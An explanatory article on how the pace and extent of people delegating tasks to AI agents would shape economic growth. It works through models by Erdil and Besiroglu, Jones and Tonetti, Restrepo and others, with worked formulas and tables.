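# Will people delegate tasks to AI fast enough for economic growth to accelerate?

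## What it means to delegate a task to AI, and why growth may depend on it

Delegating a task to an AI system means giving it a goal, letting it carry out the work and accepting the result. Asking it for help along the way falls short of delegation. The difference matters to economists because most of the case for much faster economic growth depends on AI working in place of people, not only beside them. Faster growth therefore depends partly on what AI systems can do and partly on how soon and how completely people, firms and governments delegate work to them.

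In this literature, a task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling a bank account or writing to a client, and a job is a bundle of tasks. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, code or company software to carry out a task of several steps. For example, a model is an agent when it can open the ledger, find a wrong entry and post the correction, but not when it is a chatbot that explains depreciation.

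### Levels of delegation

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) sorts tasks into four levels, based on what publicly available agents could do in October 2026. At the lowest level, an agent has no meaningful role. In augmentation, a person does the task and the AI helps step by step. In partial delegation, the agent carries out substantial steps on its own, but a person still performs at least one essential step or reviews the work before it is used. In full delegation, the agent completes the whole task to a standard that a competent worker would accept, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

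An accountant's month contains all four. (Only the bank reconciliation is their example; the other rows are illustrations.)

| Task | Level | The agent's part | The accountant's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting stock in a client's warehouse | No meaningful role | Nothing of substance | Walks the aisles and counts |
| Advising a client who may miss a loan payment | Augmentation | Looks up figures and suggests wording on request | Decides what to advise and writes the letter |
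| Preparing the monthly accounts | Partial delegation | Posts entries and drafts the statements | Queries odd items, corrects them, approves the accounts |
| Reconciling the bank statement with the ledger | Full delegation | Matches the lines and resolves the differences | Assigns the job and accepts the result |

How far a task moves up this ladder depends not only on how good the model is, but also on whether someone can state the task as a goal, whether its inputs and outputs are digital, and whether anyone other than the worker may accept the result. An agent might prepare and file a tax return without a mistake, but if the law or the firm requires a qualified person to sign it, the task stays at partial delegation.

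Partial delegation therefore covers both an accountant who spends an afternoon repairing an agent's draft and one who spends ten seconds approving it.

Other researchers define delegation by the authority transferred. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition, while *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation more narrowly as the transfer of authority to execute a task. Even executing a task can involve decisions. An agent told to "post this month's invoices" has to decide which month a late invoice belongs to. Still, people do seem to distinguish execution from decision-making. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgments about how much work an AI should do and who should hold authority over consequential decisions. An accountant might let an agent prepare every payment but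 insist on releasing the money herself.

### What AI can do, what people use it for, what they hand over

It is easy to slide between these, and a lot of confusion about AI and growth comes from doing so.

Most measures of AI's reach in the labour market measure exposure. By a widely used definition, a task is exposed if a language model, alone or with software built on it, would cut the time the task takes by at least half at equal quality. Exposure therefore measures how much AI could help with a task, which is different from whether AI can do the whole task. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give the example of a radiologist's report, which a model can make much quicker to write, though a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign. By contrast, a model that could only produce text saved little time on bank reconciliation, but an agent with access to the bank and accounting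 systems can finish it.

People can use AI heavily without delegating tasks to it. An accountant who pastes ten emails a day into a chatbot, for example, may not have delegated anything. Usage depends on prices, regulation and habit as well as on what AI can do.

The distinction matters less in the aggregate than these examples suggest. Across occupations, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that their delegability scores correlated at 0.93 with a leading exposure index, above the maximum they had set in advance for calling their index new. The same occupations rank highest on both measures. But exposure scores don't measure how much of a task can be handed over. Based on ratings by two language models, agents could do at least part of the tasks that make up 35.2% of task time in world employment, but could fully do tasks that make up only 2.5%. These figures estimate what is technically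 possible, not how much people have delegated.

### What would count as faster growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for more than a century. At that rate it doubles about every 35 years. World output, which also rises with population, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900.

Growth acceleration means a lasting rise in economic growth above its long-run rate, and even a modest one matters. After 35 years, income per person would be about 40% higher with 3% annual growth than with 2%.

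Explosive growth is a far stronger claim. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, set the threshold at 30% annual growth in world output, enough to double the world economy every two to three years. To illustrate the pace, he noted that electrification in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition by requiring output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so that a rebound after a disaster does not count.

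Growth forecasts from a single model can land far apart in the range between 2% and 30%. The growth economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulated AI's effects with a model fitted to American data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, takes from their paper a path on which output is 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. In the fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040. (The blogger himself expects at least 30%.) Growth of 13% would be a huge acceleration but well short of explosive.

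### Why replacing labour is different from helping it

Machines run into diminishing returns when the number of workers stays the same. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. If someone built a billion excellent laptops and gave them to the workers who would gain most from them, output would rise. A second billion would add less, and after ten billion another laptop would be nearly worthless, because each one needs a person to use it.

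A society can invest part of its output to have more factories or power stations next year, but it cannot get more workers the same way. Labour is also the largest input. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu put its share of world output at 65 to 70%. If AI systems could do what workers do, investment could expand this input too. More output would pay for more computer chips, which would run more AI workers, which would produce more output.

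On one prominent account, growth sped up over thousands of years through another feedback loop, in which more people had more ideas and those ideas helped feed more people. That loop broke around 1880, when richer families in the richer countries began having fewer children. AI systems that do research could restore it, with more ideas leading to more AI systems instead of more people.

All of this assumes that AI replaces workers rather than augmenting them. An accountant has limited hours however good her AI assistants are, so a tenth assistant adds little to her output. Partial delegation raises output further but eventually reaches the same limit. If an agent turns eight hours of work on a set of accounts into one hour of review, she can finish eight sets in the time one used to take. After that, more agents add nothing until the review takes less time. Economists call this kind of gain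 a level effect, a one-time rise in output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate. The laptop problem goes away completely only if no person has to do the remaining hour of review.

### From capability to output

Once an AI agent can do a task, several steps remain before measured output rises, and the process can stall at any of them.

The first requirement is that AI can do the task in ordinary conditions, not only in a demonstration. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of models that invent references. If models keep doing this, a person must stay involved wherever facts matter, and those tasks can only be partly delegated.

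Someone then has to decide to delegate. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño record four barriers that can keep a task from being fully delegated. The task may require a physical body, a legally responsible person, trust between people who meet in person, or systems and data that an agent would not normally have access to. For example, an agent could in principle do a bank reconciliation, but not if the firm won't give it a login.

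Next, the organisation has to change around the delegated task. I think the clearest example comes from Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation.

 Clancy and Besiroglu's debate *The Great Inflection?* contains a good illustration, from the economist Matt Clancy.

In an exchange published in 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu discuss what happens if machines take over half the tasks of research and finish them instantly. If the people who did those tasks sit idle, research goes no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If they retrain and move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice the workers and research takes half the time.

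The tasks that people still do then determine how fast output grows. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Economists call a task like choosing the matrix a weak link, because output depends on it and it improves more slowly than the other tasks.

Finally, the gain has to show up in the statistics. If AI makes a service very cheap and people don't want much more of it, the service shrinks as a share of the economy, and further progress in it adds little to growth. Mismeasurement is probably a smaller problem. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%.

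### A late handover or an incomplete one

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. Two of his reasons for doubt concern delegation: AI might never automate some essential tasks, and people might choose to grow slowly even if AI let them grow fast. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Benjamin Jones, an economist who commented on Davidson's work, among others, for the related objection that regulation would limit the gains.

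In their 2023 debate, Besiroglu and Clancy both assumed an AI that can do most or all of what people do, but they still disagreed about its effect on growth. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that such AI would bring explosive growth, which he defined as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Clancy gave a 10 to 20% chance.

Clancy uses a simple model to explain why growth held at about 2% in the twentieth century while machines replaced dockworkers and human computers. Suppose machines take over 1% of tasks each year, which frees 1% of the workforce for the rest. New ideas also get harder to find, so each remaining task needs 1% more hours every year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2%. In this model, growth explodes only if machines take over tasks much faster than before, or take over all of them.

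Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely needs one or the other, so the dispute is about pace. He expected AI to break the old pattern because it could take on many tasks at once, with fewer costly changes to everything around them, and because computing power grows with investment. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Some of his examples are limits on capability, such as the lack of good robots or of data about how people do their jobs. Others would remain even if AI could do the work perfectly: licences for doctors and plumbers, approval rules for drugs, audiences who want live performers, and citizens who want people to have the last word in politics and law. The progress in agents since 2023 is relevant to the capability limits but hardly at all to the others.

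Any of these obstacles can delay delegation, or cap it if people never hand over some tasks, and the two have different effects on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive if spread evenly over 80 years, because growth would be about 12% a year. Over 30 years, the same rise would mean about 36% a year. Besiroglu argued that a delay can also make the later surge sharper, because the last bottleneck holds back gains until someone removes it.

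A cap on delegation means that some share of the economy's tasks stays with people permanently, for whatever reason. Output can still rise a great deal before those tasks limit it, but afterwards it grows only as fast as they allow. Besiroglu thought Clancy's argument needed something like 25% of tasks to stay beyond AI's reach. Clancy replied that no single bottleneck had to be that big, since bottlenecks add up, and that solving old problems tends to create new ones. If he is right about the new problems, a long enough series of delays would have the same effect as a cap.

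At any one date, tasks that will be delegated later look the same as tasks that never will be. A tax return that needs an accountant's signature in 2026 counts as undelegated whether the legislature drops the rule in 2030 or keeps it permanently.

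## How the share and speed of delegation set the growth rate

Growth depends on how much of the economy's work stays with people, for whatever reason, and on how many years they take to hand over the rest to AI. A little algebra gives the growth rate from these two quantities.

### How much output rises if people keep some tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which output depends on every task. A fixed stock of inputs, I, can go to any task. (They leave open what the inputs are, but hours of work will do.) Output is

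Y = A × (average of Iᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here Iᵢ is the input on task i, A is overall productivity, and ρ is a negative number that sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = −1, σ is 1/2, and at ρ = −2 it is 1/3. As ρ becomes more negative, extra output from one task makes up for less of a shortage in another.

All tasks count equally in this economy, so output is highest when each gets the same input. The average is then I^ρ, and output is A × I.

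Now suppose people delegate everything except a share f of the tasks, and AI supplies unlimited input on the delegated ones. Because ρ is negative, a huge input raised to the power ρ is close to zero, so the delegated tasks drop out of the average and stop holding output back. The people who used to do them move to the tasks that are left, each of which gets I/f instead of I. The average becomes f × (I/f)^ρ. After the outer power of 1/ρ, output has risen by the factor

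F = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

which is the same as (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

With f = 10% and ρ = −1, the exponent is −2 and output rises 100-fold. A factor of 10 comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, each of which now has ten times as many workers. Another factor of 10 comes from the delegated tasks no longer being scarce. If the people who lost those tasks stay idle, output rises only by a factor of f^(1/ρ), which is 10 here.

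| Share of tasks people keep (f) | ρ | σ | Rise in output if freed workers move (F) | Rise if they stay idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | −2 | 0.33 | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 10% | −2 | 0.33 | 32-fold | 3-fold |
| 5% | −2 | 0.33 | 89-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 10% | −1 | 0.5 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 10% | −0.4 | 0.71 | 3,200-fold | 320-fold |

The results vary by a factor of 100 depending on ρ, which nobody has measured for the tasks that AI will take over. Erdil and Besiroglu borrow a range from studies of how easily American firms substitute machines for workers, where σ runs from 0.45 to 0.87, so they regard values of ρ below −2 as probably too pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which puts ρ at about −2.3, below that limit. They argue that the estimates for machines and workers are an upper bound on σ between tasks, because firms can also replace workers by giving machines new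 tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are. They also note that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 despite enormous growth in computing power, as one would expect if cheap computing cannot make up for everything else that production needs.

Their lower σ reduces F, but at σ = 0.3 F is still 27 for f = 10% and 7 for f = 25%. F never falls below 1/f, however low σ is, as long as freed workers move to other tasks. If they stay idle, a low σ eliminates nearly all of the gain.

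This explains how economists who use the same production function can reach very different totals. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did half of all the work people are now paid for, which accounts for a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. Their calculation holds the input to every other task constant, so it is the idle-worker version of the formula. If people and machines moved to the remaining tasks, the same assumptions would give a rise of almost 80%.

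### Refusing and being unable

Erdil and Besiroglu define f as the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply. They use the same expression for cases where people want a human therapist or teacher even though the AI is better. They point out that people still pay to watch humans play chess, though computers have long outplayed every human. They treat distrust the same way, so if people keep the important decisions because they do not trust an AI's aims, those decisions count as tasks that AI has not taken over, even if it could do them in principle.

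For tasks that customers value only when a person does them, they think an f of 5 to 10% is realistic, with σ around 0.7, which still allows output to rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They conclude that this kind of refusal is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They take f = 25% and σ = 1/3 more seriously for distrust, and say that distrust could well prevent explosive growth at those values. But elsewhere in the paper they use the same values to show that output would still rise eightfold, enough for explosive growth if it happened in under a decade. The two conclusions are compatible only because the formula gives the size of the increase but not how long it takes.

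They also concede that their framework gives no basis for choosing f, or for expecting it to be less than 25%. Some tasks would stay with people even if nobody refused to delegate them, because running an AI to do them costs as much as paying someone.

### What unlimited input hides

F is an upper limit because it assumes unlimited AI labour, which no one will have. Suppose people keep 10% of tasks, ρ is −1, and AI puts 100 times as much input into each delegated task as people used to. Output then rises 53-fold, compared with an F of 100. With only 10 times the input, it rises tenfold. The shortfall is largest when people keep very few tasks, because the amount of AI labour then limits output. When people keep 25% of tasks and ρ is −2, 10 times the input raises output 6.6-fold, compared with an F of 8.

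Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, based on a rough figure for how much computation a human brain does. That would have added little to a world labour force of several billion. The number rises every year as chips improve and more are made, but people eager to delegate could still have to wait for enough hardware.

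The formula also treats delegation as all or nothing, although much of it is partial. When an agent cuts an accountant's eight hours of work to one hour of review, that hour is a separate task and should count toward f. If every delegated task took an eighth of the human time it used to, people would still do 12.5% of all work after delegating everything, and F would be 64 at ρ = −1.

### From a bigger economy to a faster one

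An eightfold rise in output is a level effect, and its growth rate depends on how long it takes. If the rise comes evenly over T years, output grows by F^(1/T) − 1 each year. Growth stays above 30% only if T is less than

ln F / ln 1.3

For F = 8 that is about 8 years. For F = 32 it is 13 years, and for F = 100 it is 18. ("Less than a decade", the condition that Erdil and Besiroglu attach to their pessimistic case, is slightly generous.)

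| Rise in output | Spread over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-fold | 23% a year | 11% | 5% |
| 32-fold | 41% a year | 19% | 9% |
| 100-fold | 58% a year | 26% | 12% |

In the lower right corner of the table, an economy that takes 40 years to delegate 90% of its tasks, with ρ at −1, averages 12% growth, about as fast as the East Asian economies in their best years. That average is not explosive, and the only difference from the 58% case is that delegation takes 30 years longer.

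Doubling the time people take to delegate roughly halves the growth rate, while doubling the share of tasks they keep (f) reduces it by less. At ρ = −1, raising f from 10% to 20% cuts F from 100 to 25, and the longest delegation period that still gives 30% growth falls from 18 years to 12.

### Why growth could speed up late

Growth has been steady so far, but delegating tasks at a steady pace does not produce steady growth. Suppose ρ = −1, so that output is proportional to 1/f², and people delegate one percentage point of all tasks every year.

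| Year | Share people still do | Output compared with the start | Growth over the next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 4 times | 4% |
| 75 | 25% | 16 times | 9% |
| 90 | 10% | 100 times | 23% |
| 92 | 8% | 156 times | 31% |
| 95 | 5% | 400 times | 56% |

Each handover to AI frees the same number of hours, but those hours are spread over fewer and fewer remaining tasks, so each remaining task gets a bigger boost. Growth passes 30% a year when f, the share of tasks people still do, falls to about 8 times the share they delegate each year. That threshold is 8% if people delegate one percentage point of tasks a year, and about 25% if they delegate three. When σ is lower, growth is more concentrated at the end.

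Erdil and Besiroglu answer the objection that AI will take over tasks too slowly for explosive growth. They say that if people can eventually delegate everything, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth near the end. They also doubt that full automation could take 80 years. The slowest path they find plausible takes 30 to 40 years from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy. If automation proceeded at a steady pace over 35 years, annual growth would pass 30% in about year 27.

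Their estimate of 30 to 40 years covers the time needed to gather enough computing power to train AI on the hardest tasks, but not the time people then take to accept the result.

Delegating a steady one percentage point of the original tasks each year is a strong assumption, because it means people hand over a growing fraction of the tasks they still do. That fraction is 1% in the first year but 10% by the time f is 10%. If people instead delegate a constant fraction of their remaining tasks each year, growth stays at roughly that fraction divided by 1−σ, with no late acceleration. For 30% growth, they must delegate about an eighth of their remaining tasks each year if σ = 1/2, and about a sixth if σ = 0.3.

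Which of the two better describes the last tenth of tasks depends on why people still do them. If those tasks remain because AI found them hardest, one breakthrough might let it take over many of them at once. If they remain because people care who does them, or because the law reserves them for people, delegating the last tenth could take far longer than delegating the first.

### What happens if delegation stops partway

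If the share of tasks AI can do is permanently capped, the acceleration never reaches its final stage. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reports simulations of this case, using a modified version of a model that Davidson published in 2023. In the original model, the share rises with the size of the largest training run until it reaches 100%. The modified version caps the share below 100% and changes nothing else.

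| Share of tasks people keep for good | Peak growth of world output | How long growth stays at 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no cap) | 85% | without end |
| 5% | 71% | 47 years |
| 10% | 60% | 34 years |
| 20% | 44% | 14 years |
| 40% | 23% | 10 years |
| 60% | 12% | 5 years |
| 80% | 6% | never |

In this model, growth can become explosive even if people permanently keep a fifth of all tasks for themselves. Peak growth falls below 30% once the share they keep passes some threshold between a fifth and two fifths. If they kept four fifths, growth would still peak at 6%, twice the rate at which the world economy has grown since 1900.

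After the peak, growth gradually falls until it matches the rate of improvement in the slowest-improving task. A cap on delegation therefore has little effect on whether growth accelerates, but it greatly shortens the acceleration. Growth stays in double digits for 34 years if people keep 10% of tasks, but for only 14 years if they keep 20%.

In a second experiment, some tasks are much harder to automate, but still possible. When 30% of tasks need a million times more training computation than the rest, growth peaks at 35%, compared with 109% in that experiment's baseline, and full automation comes 12 years, rather than 5, after growth first reaches double digits. In some of these runs, growth peaks before full automation.

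Apart from any caps, both experiments assume that computing power sets the pace and that the economy uses each new ability at once. Their dates and peaks depend on this assumption. The text accompanying the simulations acknowledges that growth depends on deployment rather than capability, and it lists laws and tastes that slow deployment, but it treats them as a ceiling rather than a delay. If people took forty years to hand over the 60% of tasks that AI takes over within about ten years in the model, the 23% peak would be much lower.

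### Whose pace the models use

Forecasts made with full models of the economy differ mostly because they fill in this missing speed differently.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% of the same tasks in 2023, which means people gave up about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year. Dividing this rate by 1−σ, with σ at 0.3, gives growth of about 2.4% a year from delegation alone. In their accounts, labour productivity grew by 2.3%.

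These shares come from OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, which was asked to list each industry's tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in successive decades. It was told to allow for the fraction of farms that had automated a task, so a task that tractors did on only half the farms counted as half automated. The 1.7% therefore measures the use of machines rather than their invention, and it already reflects seventy years of slow adoption, cautious managers, union rules and customers who preferred a person. Projecting it forward assumes that people will be about as reluctant to hand work to AI as they were to hand it to combine harvesters and spreadsheets.

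The estimate is uncertain. Robustness checks in the paper show that if the true rate were half of what the tool reported, much of the paper's account of past growth would no longer hold.

They run two futures. In one, the whole economy continues at the pace of American private business. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the other, every industry behaves like the computer industry, where people gave up 4.2% of their remaining tasks each year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% around 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. (These figures come from the version of March 2026, which warns that the numbers may change. The fastest path that Bayesian Investor discussed in July was faster still, and a newer version of Jones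 and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, has since come out as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research.)

The two futures are so far apart because of a single ratio. Its numerator is the yearly improvement of people at their own tasks (0.5%) plus the handover rate divided by 1−σ, and its denominator is the growth rate of total output (3%). If the ratio is above 1, growth explodes, because more output pays for more research, which lets machines take over more tasks. The ratio is almost exactly 1 at the private-business pace and about 2 at the computer pace. By this measure, the American economy has been close to the threshold for explosive growth for seventy years, but at that pace the explosion would take more than a century to arrive.

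A permanent cap on delegation also matters little at first in the model. In the private-business future, a world where people always keep about 3% of tasks is indistinguishable for 75 years from one where they eventually delegate everything. After that, growth in the capped world falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at the tasks they keep.

They also estimate how much growth would have been lost if American businesses had given machines no new tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving as fast as they actually did. At least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened, or at least 57% if σ is as low as 0.1. When a firm switches a task from a person to a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain builds up over the following decades because the machine improves faster than the person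 would have, by at least three percentage points a year. A firm that delays delegating a task to AI may therefore notice almost no loss for the first year or two.

In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, the economy invests in chips and AI research, and the amount of effective computation determines which tasks AI can do and how soon. A single planner makes all the decisions, aiming to maximize consumption over time. The model does not include delays while managers learn to trust AI or regulators approve it.

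*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti do. Growth can pass 20% when AI is able to do 30% of tasks, and 30% when it can do between half and 70%. This is because, under the formula for F with the model's default ρ of −0.65, delegating 30% of tasks multiplies output by about 2.5. If this takes five years, growth is about 20% a year. In the model's default run, AI takes over the early tasks at about that pace, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

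The model has three optional frictions that slow growth: AI developers invest less because they don't capture the full value of their research, investors are unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work. With all three switched on, growth in the model is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

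Two of these frictions reduce investment, and the third keeps people idle after AI takes over their tasks, so none of them is a reluctance to delegate. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the criticism that the model leaves out how technology spreads through the economy, and they say in a note that their percentages refer to what AI could do, not what it does. GATE therefore gives a rough idea of how fast the economy could grow if people delegated every task as soon as AI could do it. Its 12% is not a forecast for a world where AI can do 40% of tasks but people let it do only 15%.

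The economist Daron Acemoglu uses a different method and reaches the lowest estimate. In a 2024 paper, he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, as 梁 (2026) explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* ("Who wants to experience mass unemployment?"). This calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result from 1978. It gives a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

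The share of tasks reflects his assumption about adoption. If the average saving were 15%, for instance, a total of 0.66% would mean that AI affected only 4.4% of the economy's work in a decade. The savings matter too, but less than one might expect. Even if AI did that 4.4% with unlimited input, output would rise by only about 9% at σ = 1/2. In this kind of calculation, a small share of delegated tasks leads almost directly to a small total. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used other empirical inputs in the same framework and got 0.7 percentage points a year.

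Multiplying the share of tasks delegated by the saving per task also makes the gain proportional to the share, so delegating twice as many tasks doubles the gain. This is a good approximation when people delegate little work, but it cannot produce the late acceleration, in which the last tasks delegated are worth far more than the first. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years and is not a limit on later gains.

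Economists Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron think their colleagues spend too much effort on what AI can do. They argue that models should look at how fast AI spreads and how much of each job it can eventually reach. Brothers Judd Blog's *SUBTRACTING LABOR AND ENERGY COSTS* (2026) reposts an article on their working paper, which predicts about $2 trillion in long-run output gains and the loss of about 20 million American jobs.

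### Whether the tasks people keep have to limit growth

All the capped scenarios assume that σ is below 1 between every pair of tasks, so any task people keep eventually holds back the rest. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) drops that assumption and sorts work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. Restrepo's examples include food, energy, science, logistics, decision-making and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows without limit, and its price stays bounded. His examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges. He calls the examples illustrative.

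He then supposes that AI can do any task given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, AI does all the bottleneck work and output grows as fast as computing power. People may still do some of the supplementary work, but he writes that this "does not hinder growth".

In Restrepo's model, people keep supplementary work because replacing them isn't worth the computing power. But whether work is supplementary depends on how much the rest of the economy needs it, not on why people do it. So the result should also hold when people refuse on principle to delegate. If diners always insist on human waiters, the number of waiters limits how many meals people eat in restaurants, but everything else can keep growing.

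In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, every task is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, including waiting tables, because with ρ below zero, output cannot grow without limit while the amount done of any group of tasks stays fixed. The two models have different implications for whether people would spend a growing share of their income on being waited on if output grew a thousandfold and the supply of human waiters stayed the same. If they would, waiters are a bottleneck, but if they would eat at home instead, a preference for human waiters would slow growth very little.

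Some kinds of refusal to delegate still slow growth in Restrepo's framework. An accountant who insists on releasing payments herself keeps a small piece of decision-making, which Restrepo lists as a bottleneck. People may want to keep the work that growth most depends on, or mostly work that it can do without. Surveys about which tasks people want a person to do offer some evidence on this, though they don't cover prices.

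Restrepo describes where an economy ends up, not how long it takes to get there. He discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

### The argument over weak links

The strongest criticism of Jones and Tonetti is that their model contains nothing specific to AI. Coey notes that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but in practice companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them up, because that is where the money would be. The model has no digital workers either. Coey suggests adding a stock of them that grows with investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour directly. He also doubts that parameters fitted to the past forty years will hold when AI changes how people do research. (The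 feedback from AI to AI research is a large subject of its own.)

Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so a better machine never makes a person faster at a task she keeps. Coey also asks what would change if people and machines did bottleneck tasks together, which may be closer to how people use AI on at least some tasks. This matters most in the capped case, where people keep some tasks forever and long-run growth equals the rate at which they get better at them. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year. If augmentation raised it to 3%, long-run growth would be faster than US growth in the twentieth century, even if people never delegated those tasks.

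Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over tasks much earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

Coey acknowledges that these extensions are much easier to propose than to build, and cites the economists' saying "It takes a model to beat a model". GATE comes closest to being such a model because it includes digital workers, and it produces very fast growth. But it also leaves out slow adoption, so it can't be used to determine which omission matters more.

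Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and offer 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, because AI will affect GDP with long and uneven delays. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They are responding largely to forecasts from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more.

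We can use the formula for F to calculate what share of today's tasks people would have to delegate to sustain each of these forecast growth rates for 15 years. The calculation assumes that σ is 0.3, that AI supplies unlimited input on delegated tasks, and that nothing else adds to growth.

| Growth over 15 years | Share of today's human tasks that people would have to delegate |
| --- | --- |
| 2.4% a year (the pace since 1950) | 22% |
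| 4.5% a year (Moll and Imas's baseline) | 37% |
| 10% a year | 63% |
| 30% a year | 94% |

The real requirements could be somewhat lower, because some of the extra output will go into more machines and research, or higher, because AI's input won't be unlimited. But the rows show roughly what each side has to believe. Moll and Imas's baseline assumes that people will delegate over 50% more than they would at the historical pace. Someone who expects 10% growth has to think that by the early 2040s people will have delegated nearly two thirds of what they do now.

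Jones is less certain about the long run than his models might suggest. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, he says growth could accelerate markedly, perhaps to more than 5% a year, if AI removes almost all the weak links, which he expects to take decades. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents the same article as a case for small effects in the medium term, even if AI keeps improving very fast. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, but he finished the article before the company approached him about a job.

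Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI that can do most or all of people's work arrives within the century. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. They think regulation, slow automation and distrust of AI are each unlikely to block explosive growth, and that a preference for work done by people is very unlikely to.

They warn against adding these up as independent risks, because several depend on σ. If σ is high, none of them slows growth much, and if it is very low, several could hold growth back at once. Delays may not add up either, because a society that regulates AI heavily probably also distrusts it, so the delays may overlap. However, the shares of tasks that people keep for different reasons do add up, as Clancy told Besiroglu. If the law reserves 8% of tasks for people, customers insist on a person for another 8%, and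 managers do not trust AI with a further 9%, then f is 25%, even though each reason covers less than a tenth of the economy's work.

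## The cost of specifying and checking delegated work

People may keep doing a task that an AI agent could do because delegating it takes too much effort. Someone has to explain the task, check the result and fix any mistakes. If that takes longer than doing the task, delegating saves nothing, even if the agent is free to use.

### When handing over a task pays

Let H be the time an accountant needs to do a task herself, S the time she needs to specify it for an agent, V the time she needs to check the result, and p the chance that the result is right. If she redoes wrong results from scratch, delegation takes

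S + V + (1 − p) × H

on average. It saves time if this is less than H, which means that S + V must be less than p × H.

Suppose a task takes a worker an hour, she can explain it to an AI agent in five minutes, and the agent gets it right 80% of the time. Redoing the failed tasks herself adds an average of 12 minutes per task. If checking takes 10 minutes, delegation takes 5 + 10 + 12 = 27 minutes on average, which saves more than half her time. If checking takes 40 minutes, delegation takes 57 minutes, and she has little reason to delegate. If checking takes more than 43 minutes, she is faster doing the task herself.

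A better agent doesn't help much when checking is slow. A worker who spends 45 minutes explaining a task and checking the result would still spend 45 minutes if the agent were always right, because she wouldn't know that it was. She saves more time only after repeated use makes her confident enough to check less.

Explaining is a smaller obstacle for recurring work. If five minutes of instructions cover fifty bank reconciliations, S is six seconds for each. For a one-off job that depends on things she knows about the client but never wrote down, S can be longer than H.

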